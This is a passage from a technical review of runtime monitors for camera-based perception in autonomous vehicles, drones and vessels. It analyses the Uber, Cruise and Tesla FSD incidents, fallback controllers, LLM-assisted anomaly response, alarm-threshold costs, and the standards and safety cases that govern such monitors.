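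The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The software was also designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so after the delay it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

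The changing labels could have served as a warning. The third change came about 3.8 seconds before impact. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop and had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. An alarm after the third change would have come about a second and a half before braking had to start.

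But that rule benefits from hindsight. Labels for distant objects may change often on uneventful trips, and the public record doesn't include how often they did. The monitor would also have had to match detections by position, because the software treated each relabelled object as new. Another check could have compared predictions with what happened next, since an object predicted to stay still kept reappearing closer to the car's lane. Both checks use only the system's outputs.

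The case for a camera-feature monitor is weaker. A person wheeling a bicycle across a dark road may have been rare in the training data, which the NTSB doesn't describe. But Uber's operators had occasionally met people crossing between intersections, and the operators' training covered it. In the forward camera's recording, the woman became visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first. By then it was slightly too late for the software to stop the car within its own braking limits. A CUSUM chart set to give one false alarm an hour would have needed about 1.8 seconds to detect a one-sigma rise in the monitor's scores. A monitor using features from the lidar network might have reacted sooner, but we can't tell from tests of vision encoders how well it would have worked.

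The operator would still have had to respond to an earlier alarm. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. An audible alarm 3.8 seconds before impact would have left a distracted operator less than two seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. The agency also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test cars and for rarely checking video of the remaining one, problems that a feature monitor would not have fixed.

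### What Uber and Volvo tested afterwards

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the closest thing to a replay. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, when she was 88 metres away. The software correctly predicted that she would cross, and it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

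If Uber's account of its own simulation is right, the recorded data contained enough information to prevent the crash. Among other changes, the new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. The simulation tested improved driving software rather than a monitor, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from recognising the woman and how much from remembering where she had been.

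Volvo tested a different safeguard, the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. This system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction, assuming ideal sensors. According to the NTSB, the factory system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of the 20. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

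Volvo's system recognised pedestrians independently of Uber's software and could brake by itself. Its success in simulation supports adding a second pedestrian detector, which is a different safeguard from a second encoder that flags unusual images.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward, dragging her underneath it for about six metres. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents.

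| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The taxi labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer away |
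| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts moving again |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Some of the faults before impact were unrelated to unfamiliar images. The taxi had recognised both the woman and the Nissan. It had tracked her for more than half a minute and still labelled her correctly when the Nissan hit her. Its software compared her path and the Nissan's with the taxi's planned path, but didn't consider that the Nissan and the woman might collide.

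The input became unusual once the Nissan struck her in view of the taxi's cameras. She was on the Nissan's bonnet and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided touching her if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. An alarm at the first collision would have come 2.1 seconds before that deadline.

A person on the roof of a moving car is surely rare in training data, so a monitor that scored that part of the image might have reacted. But the taxi still intermittently labeled her a pedestrian, which suggests that her features partly resembled those of ordinary pedestrians. The taxi's outputs gave a more direct warning, because it stopped continuously tracking a pedestrian a few feet away who had not walked off. It eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle in its lane, which it treated as possibly a person.

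Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have avoided it even by reacting to the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably wouldn't have either. Koopman argues from Exponent's braking calculation that the taxi had enough time if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. The calculation supports Koopman about the braking, but a monitor that raised an alarm only when she landed would have had no time to process an image.

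### The second movement

The dragging is a better case for a feature monitor. After a collision, Cruise's software had to choose whether to stay still or pull over. It had misjudged the woman's position, so it classified the frontal impact as a side collision and chose to pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the software should have let it stop, but the software's map had the edge of that lane wrong. Unlike in Tempe, the changing labels didn't contribute to this decision. Exponent found that the software responded the same way to a collision with any non-vehicle as to one with a pedestrian.

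Throughout this time, the wide-angle camera on the taxi's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected her legs, but after the impact it neither classified nor tracked them. Legs sticking out from under the car are extremely unusual in a side-camera image. At ten images a second, a monitor would have received about 18 between the impact and the taxi moving again. If its alarm could have kept the taxi stationary, the monitor might have prevented the dragging. But to detect the legs, it would probably have had to score each patch of the image separately, instead of averaging over the frame or checking only the objects a detector reported.

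A simpler rule could have done the same job. Koopman points out that the taxi had evidence it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. He thinks it should not have moved again without at least a decision from the remote assistance team. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, attributed the fault to the collision detection software, and Cruise recalled all 950 copies. Cruise says the corrected version would have kept the taxi stationary. The correction fixed one decision rule and, like Uber's new software, did not test a novelty monitor.

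Cruise also estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. So a monitor trained on failures would have had few or no real examples to learn from, though engineers could have simulated the situation if they had thought of it.

A different kind of anomaly check eventually stopped the taxi. The woman's body resisted the taxi's movement, and the rotation of the left rear wheel no longer matched that of the other wheels. This mismatch put the software into a degraded state, which stopped the taxi. Without the check, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). Like a feature monitor is meant to, the check worked without identifying what was wrong, but it reacted four seconds after the dragging began.

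### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that needs constant human supervision and perceives the road through cameras alone. The investigation into FSD directly concerns a runtime monitor, the degradation detection system that Tesla introduced when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. This system is meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

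NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA estimates that the new stage covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million.

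The alleged defect has also changed and now concerns the monitor more than the driving. In its opening document, NHTSA (2024) described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In 2026, it described a failure of the degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD didn't detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

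Of the incidents here, these crashes give the clearest reason to monitor more than the outputs. If a system detects a vehicle and then loses it, the outputs show the loss, as with the disappearing pedestrian in San Francisco. But if it never detects the vehicle, the outputs may look the same as on an empty road, and only the image, the features or another sensor could reveal the problem.

Even so, a feature monitor might not have raised an alarm. If Tesla's training data contain plenty of glare and fog, such images won't look novel, even when the network can't find a car in them. Light fog was also hard to detect with every encoder tested on street scenes. A threshold low enough to catch it could trigger alarms on many drives that FSD would have handled well. The driver needs to know whether the cameras can still reveal a stopped car ahead. The content check proposed for aircraft landing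 is closer to testing this than a distance from the training data is.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July with answers due by 12 August, names two visibility detectors in the existing monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, the agency asks how many training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, where the classification threshold lies, and how many true and false alarms the detector gave. These questions suggest that the detectors are classifiers trained on examples of poor visibility rather than novelty scores.

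The request also covers how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. Without those figures, nobody outside Tesla can say how much time a better monitor would have gained.

Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting a fatal crash from November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. This is the closest thing in these records to a test of a better monitor on real crashes. But the estimate comes from the manufacturer, and the update could have affected a crash without preventing it. NHTSA doesn't say how Tesla reached the figure or whether it replayed any camera data.

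Detecting poor visibility isn't enough if the driver misses the warning. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked Tesla why.

Other failures of the same system may involve ordinary images. The news site Electrek reports that NHTSA is separately investigating 58 incidents in which FSD broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or crossing into oncoming lanes. A red light in clear weather is a familiar sight, so if perception identified it and the planner failed to respond, a novelty monitor would have had nothing unusual to detect. If glare hid the light, a visibility monitor might have helped. The number of incidents alone doesn't show how often either happened.

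### Separating unfamiliar input from other faults

The last column of the table gives counterfactual judgements, not test results.

| Incident | Unusual input | What perception reported | Time for an alarm to work | Other faults | Would a feature alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Person pushing a bicycle across a dark road | An object with changing labels, never "pedestrian" | About 1.5 s after the third label change; almost none from camera images | Lost motion history, wrong predictions, delayed braking, distracted operator | Unlikely with camera features; a check on the labels was more promising |
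| Cruise, before impact | Person thrown from another car | Pedestrian, then intermittent tracking | 2.1 s from the Nissan's collision | Failure to anticipate the first collision, late braking | Possibly |
| Cruise, after impact | Legs sticking out from under the taxi | Side collision; legs briefly detected but not tracked | 1.8 s before it moved again | Wrong position, map error, choice to pull over | Plausibly, if the alarm could keep the taxi still |
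| Tesla, poor visibility | Glare, fog or dust | Often no degraded state; in some crashes, no vehicle ahead | Unknown | Late or missing alerts | Plausibly, if the images differed enough from the training data |

In both robotaxi cases, the software failed to retain information about a person. Uber's discarded the woman's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost track of someone who had just been hit nearby. A feature monitor that scores each image separately can't detect that a person visible two seconds ago is wrongly missing. A control chart uses earlier scores, but those scores don't record who was in the road. Checking that tracked objects don't vanish or jump between labels would address this fault more directly.

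These incidents also show how false alarms can weaken a safeguard. Uber delayed emergency braking because it expected false alarms, and the delay used up most of the time left after its software detected the danger. According to the NTSB, when Uber resumed testing without the delay, it reported no increase in hard braking caused by false alarms. Its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at the speed of the Tempe crash. NHTSA has asked Tesla for details of every update meant to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they cause, including whether the update made the system miss more real cases.

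A convincing replay of the Uber crash in Tempe would also have to include uneventful trips, to show how often the monitor raises false alarms. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and one loop took about 23 minutes. A monitor with one false alarm an hour would have raised nearly 20,000 over those trips.

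## What should the agent do when the alarm sounds, and what do rules require?

An alarm is useful only if the agent can respond safely in the time left. The possible responses differ in how fast they are, what consequences they have when the alarm is false, and how easily the agent can reverse them.

| Response | Best suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | One unusual image | The agent keeps moving towards whatever caused the alarm |
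| Rely on other sensors | Either kind of alarm | Radar can confirm an obstacle but can't read a traffic light |
| Stop safely | Drift, or an obstacle close ahead | The stopping place may be dangerous |
| Hand over to a person | Drift | It takes many seconds |
| Log data for retraining | Drift, and repeated one-image alarms | It doesn't help on the current trip |

An alarm based on one image is often false and may leave little time to react, so the response should be quick and reversible. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², slowing from 50 to 30 km/h shortens a car's braking distance from about 14 metres to 5. It also gives the monitor more images before the car reaches the object. If those images look normal, the car can speed up again.

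A drift alarm from a control chart probably means a sustained change in conditions. The car can keep to a lower speed, end the trip somewhere suitable or ask a person to take over. A handover is rarely fast enough to avoid an obstacle. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on automated inland vessels suggesting that operators need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified scenarios. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 280 metres in 20 seconds.

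### A fallback plan that works without the camera

A drone that loses its vision above a busy road can't safely land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller designed to avoid such situations. It uses model-predictive control (MPC), which predicts the machine's motion several steps ahead, chooses the best series of actions, carries out the first, then plans again.

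1. The engineer defines a recovery set, the states in which the machine can stay safe without its vision network. For a drone, this could mean being on the ground away from the road.
2. At every step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback must reach the recovery set within a fixed time, using only measurements that don't depend on the network.
3. Both plans must start with the same action, so the fallback is still available after the machine has carried it out.
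4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the machine follows the fallback plan it has already computed.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It slowed until it found a fallback that reached the far side, then crossed. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the vision failed had to crash-land on the road. These simulations assumed a perfect monitor.

A second test used an imperfect monitor. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings steered a simulated aircraft along a runway, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and its score was the reconstruction error. It therefore monitored the input images rather than the encoder's internal features, but the controller could equally use a score based on those features.

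The threshold came from a form of conformal prediction that limits missed failures instead of false alarms. This method needs examples of failure, which in this case were runs where the network misjudged the aircraft's heading by more than 7 degrees or its sideways position by more than 1.3 metres. It needs at least 20 such runs to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%. Like the earlier guarantees, this one weakens when conditions change.

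Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more. Even with the miss rate limited to 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose network was working properly. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the stops prevented an aircraft from leaving it. In most of the other stops, the network's estimates were poor but would not have caused a failure. The controller can't return to normal operation after an alarm, which is acceptable in heavy rain but wasteful after one odd image.

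### A fast check followed by a slower judgement

To resume normal operation after an alarm, an agent needs a way to decide whether the alarm matters. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called AESOP that divides the work between two models.

The fast check runs continuously. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a language model turns the list into an embedding, a feature vector for text. The check then computes a score from how closely this vector matches stored ones from normal operation. An unusual score triggers a large language model, which chooses between continuing and taking one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field. While this model runs, the controller keeps the drone on a path from which it can still reach all those options, which in practice usually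 means slowing down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. The 2023 controller, which doesn't allow for the wait, succeeded in 23% of cases, and a controller that started planning only after the alarm succeeded in 15%. These figures don't measure whether the model's decision was right. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

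The safety guarantee holds only if the language model answers within the time allowed. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, during which the drone flew about 4 metres. On the real drone's computer, the fast check took about 0.05 seconds, but GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds to answer over the network and GPT-4 took 18.9. The real drone used GPT-3.5, which correctly let the landing continue when an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and chose a different landing site when another drone occupied the first.

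Sinha and colleagues also compared fast checks in a driving simulator, including two that used image features.

| Fast check | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, driving detector's features | 40% | 13% |
| CLIP image features | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP image features, calibrated on other routes | 99% | 57% |
| Text embeddings from a correct list of objects | 95% | 5% |

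CLIP's features record the look of a street as well as its contents, so an ordinary but unfamiliar route set off the alarm on more than half of the normal images. Text embeddings of object lists avoid this problem because the lists leave out most of the scene's appearance. But the test supplied perfect lists, and a real detector makes mistakes. A second stage can dismiss false alarms, but if it must do this for half of all images, the agent will spend much of its time slowing down and waiting.

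### Preparing the response in advance

Slow reasoning is less of a problem if the agent does it before the alarm. FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), uses a vision-language model to look for possible landing places during a drone's normal flight. Another model lists general dangers, such as high temperature or being near people. These queries took 4 to 16 seconds on the drone. After an alarm, the system only has to check nearby objects against the list, which took 0.01 seconds, and plan a path, which took 1.3 seconds on average.

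On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, the danger check reached a balanced accuracy of 90% with the best text-embedding model, and 73% and 66% with two others. FORTRESS depends on a separate monitor to raise the alarm, and it plans only for fixed destinations. Ganai and colleagues leave merging into a lane of moving traffic for future work.

Christensen and colleagues tested what a boat could do before a remote operator takes over. A vision-language model chooses one of several short paths that stay on open water, or has the boat hold its position. The operator can override it at any time. At least 11 people judged which choices were acceptable in 40 harbour scenes, some with fires or flags that warn of divers. GPT-5 made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always taking the path farthest to starboard. With only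 40 scenes, the uncertainty ranges overlap.

GPT-5 took about 16 seconds to choose, so this response is practical on a boat mainly because boats move slowly. In five trials on the water, the complete handover worked, but the researchers triggered the alarm by hand, so the trials tested only the response, not the monitor.

### Choosing a threshold by its costs

The best threshold depends on how common hazards are and on what each mistake costs. Suppose that, as in the earlier single-feature example, normal images have an average score of 0 and hazardous ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A hazard here means that carrying on would cause a failure and stopping would prevent it. If a share π of images is hazardous, stopping at score s is worthwhile when

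π × p(s | hazard) × cost of a miss > (1 − π) × p(s | normal) × cost of a needless stop

For these two distributions, the best threshold is

s* = 1 + ½ log [(1 − π) × cost of a needless stop / (π × cost of a miss)]

| Hazard rate | Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Best threshold | Hazards caught | Normal images that cause a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | −0.15 | 98% | 56% |
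| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

Making hazards ten times rarer has the same effect as making needless stops ten times as costly. In the last row, the best threshold reduces total expected cost by only about 5% compared with no monitor.

A milder response can do better. Suppose slowing down is a hundredth as bad as a needless stop and prevents half the failures. At the hazard rate in the last row, the best threshold for slowing down is 1.35. The monitor then catches 74% of hazards and slows the agent on 9% of normal images, and the expected loss falls by 28%. An engineer could use a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for stopping.

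Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors, which together rejected about 3.2 correct results for every error they caught. Using all three is therefore worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 3.2 times as harmful as a needless rejection. For the out-of-model-scope monitor alone, the ratio is about 1.7.

### The danger of stopping in traffic

A needless stop can do much more harm than a delay. If one in 100 needless stops on a motorway led to a crash as serious as the one the monitor was meant to prevent, a miss could be at most 100 times as harmful as a needless stop. That would move the best threshold from the table's first row to its third, and the monitor would catch about half as many hazards.

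Engineers call the result of such a stop a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard SAE J3016, which defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The paper does not call this a safe condition, because a stopped vehicle may still face more risk than is acceptable. A car stopped in a live lane with fast traffic behind it could be an example.

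*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) also cites research showing that when and how a vehicle stops after a fault affects safety. It argues that some faults call for a vehicle to keep driving with reduced abilities, while others require only that it can stop. With a dirty camera and working radar, for example, a car might be able to continue slowly to the next exit. But moving can be more dangerous than staying put, as it was when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

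### What standards and laws ask for

None of the documents in this table requires a feature monitor. They generally specify what a manufacturer must achieve or demonstrate and leave the choice of detector open. Several are still changing, so an engineer should check for versions later than those dated here.

| Document | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | International standard, 2022 | Reducing hazards that occur when a vehicle system has no fault but its design is inadequate for the situation |
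| ISO/PAS 8800 | Publicly available specification, 2024 | Managing the safety of AI in road vehicles during development and use |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | A safety case for an autonomous product, with measures to track in service |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Second issue of a concept paper, 2024 | Defined operating conditions and monitoring in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Law adopted in 2024 | Collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life |
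| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Draft prepared for adoption in 2026 | A safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Amended in 2025 | Reports of certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance |

ISO 21448 is closely relevant to feature monitoring because a camera network can work as built and still misread an unfamiliar scene. The standard's goal is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A novelty monitor could help find the unknown ones, as could test driving or field reports.

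EASA's guidance, with the three monitoring targets described earlier, is the most specific, but it doesn't prescribe a score such as the Mahalanobis distance. Dario and colleagues cite EASA among the authorities that stress the need for out-of-distribution monitoring.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers how a provider gathers evidence after a product goes on sale. That evidence could include a monitor's logs, but the article doesn't require a runtime alarm. As adopted in 2024, the Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own sector's laws, so Article 72 doesn't apply to them directly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

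Some rules specify what must follow detection. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, ISO 34503 requires an automated vehicle that reaches the limits of its operating domain to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre or hand over to a person who is ready to drive. Christensen and colleagues describe a draft international code that requires an autonomous vessel to detect when it has left its operating domain, enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately.

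### How a monitor supports a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documented evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one by working from the system's hazards down to requirements for each component. For a delivery drone, the hazard might be landing on a person. The vision network would then have to detect people at the landing site, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm when the network can't do so reliably.

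Hodge and colleagues want these requirements to be measurable, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. They warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time can still fail dangerously in the remaining 1%. A high AUROC may matter less than a low rate of misses, although too many false alarms can slow the system and make operators distrust it. They also note that few studies report the longest time a monitor can take, which a safety case for a fast-moving robot needs.

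The argument must cover both the alarm and the response. Suppose the drone's monitor catches 90% of hazards in time, a fallback is available in 95% of those cases, and the fallback works 98% of the time. The complete system prevents about 84% of failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting each of these parts, including failed handovers and needless interventions. It measures the delay from the start of the hazard, as judged by someone outside the system, to the first alert that a person or machine can act on.

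An alarm in service can also be evidence against the safety case. If a drone approved for dry weather keeps raising alarms in drizzle, the safety case's assumptions about operating conditions may be wrong. The drone may still fly safely in drizzle, but the existing safety case doesn't cover it. Hodge and colleagues say that such a shift can require engineers to retrain the network and the monitor, and to revise the description of operating conditions and the safety case.

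*Towards Safe World Models* treats the deployed system as a particular combination of network weights, monitor thresholds, controller and safety rules. If a software update includes a retrained vision encoder, the engineer therefore has to remeasure the false-alarm and miss rates that the safety case relies on.
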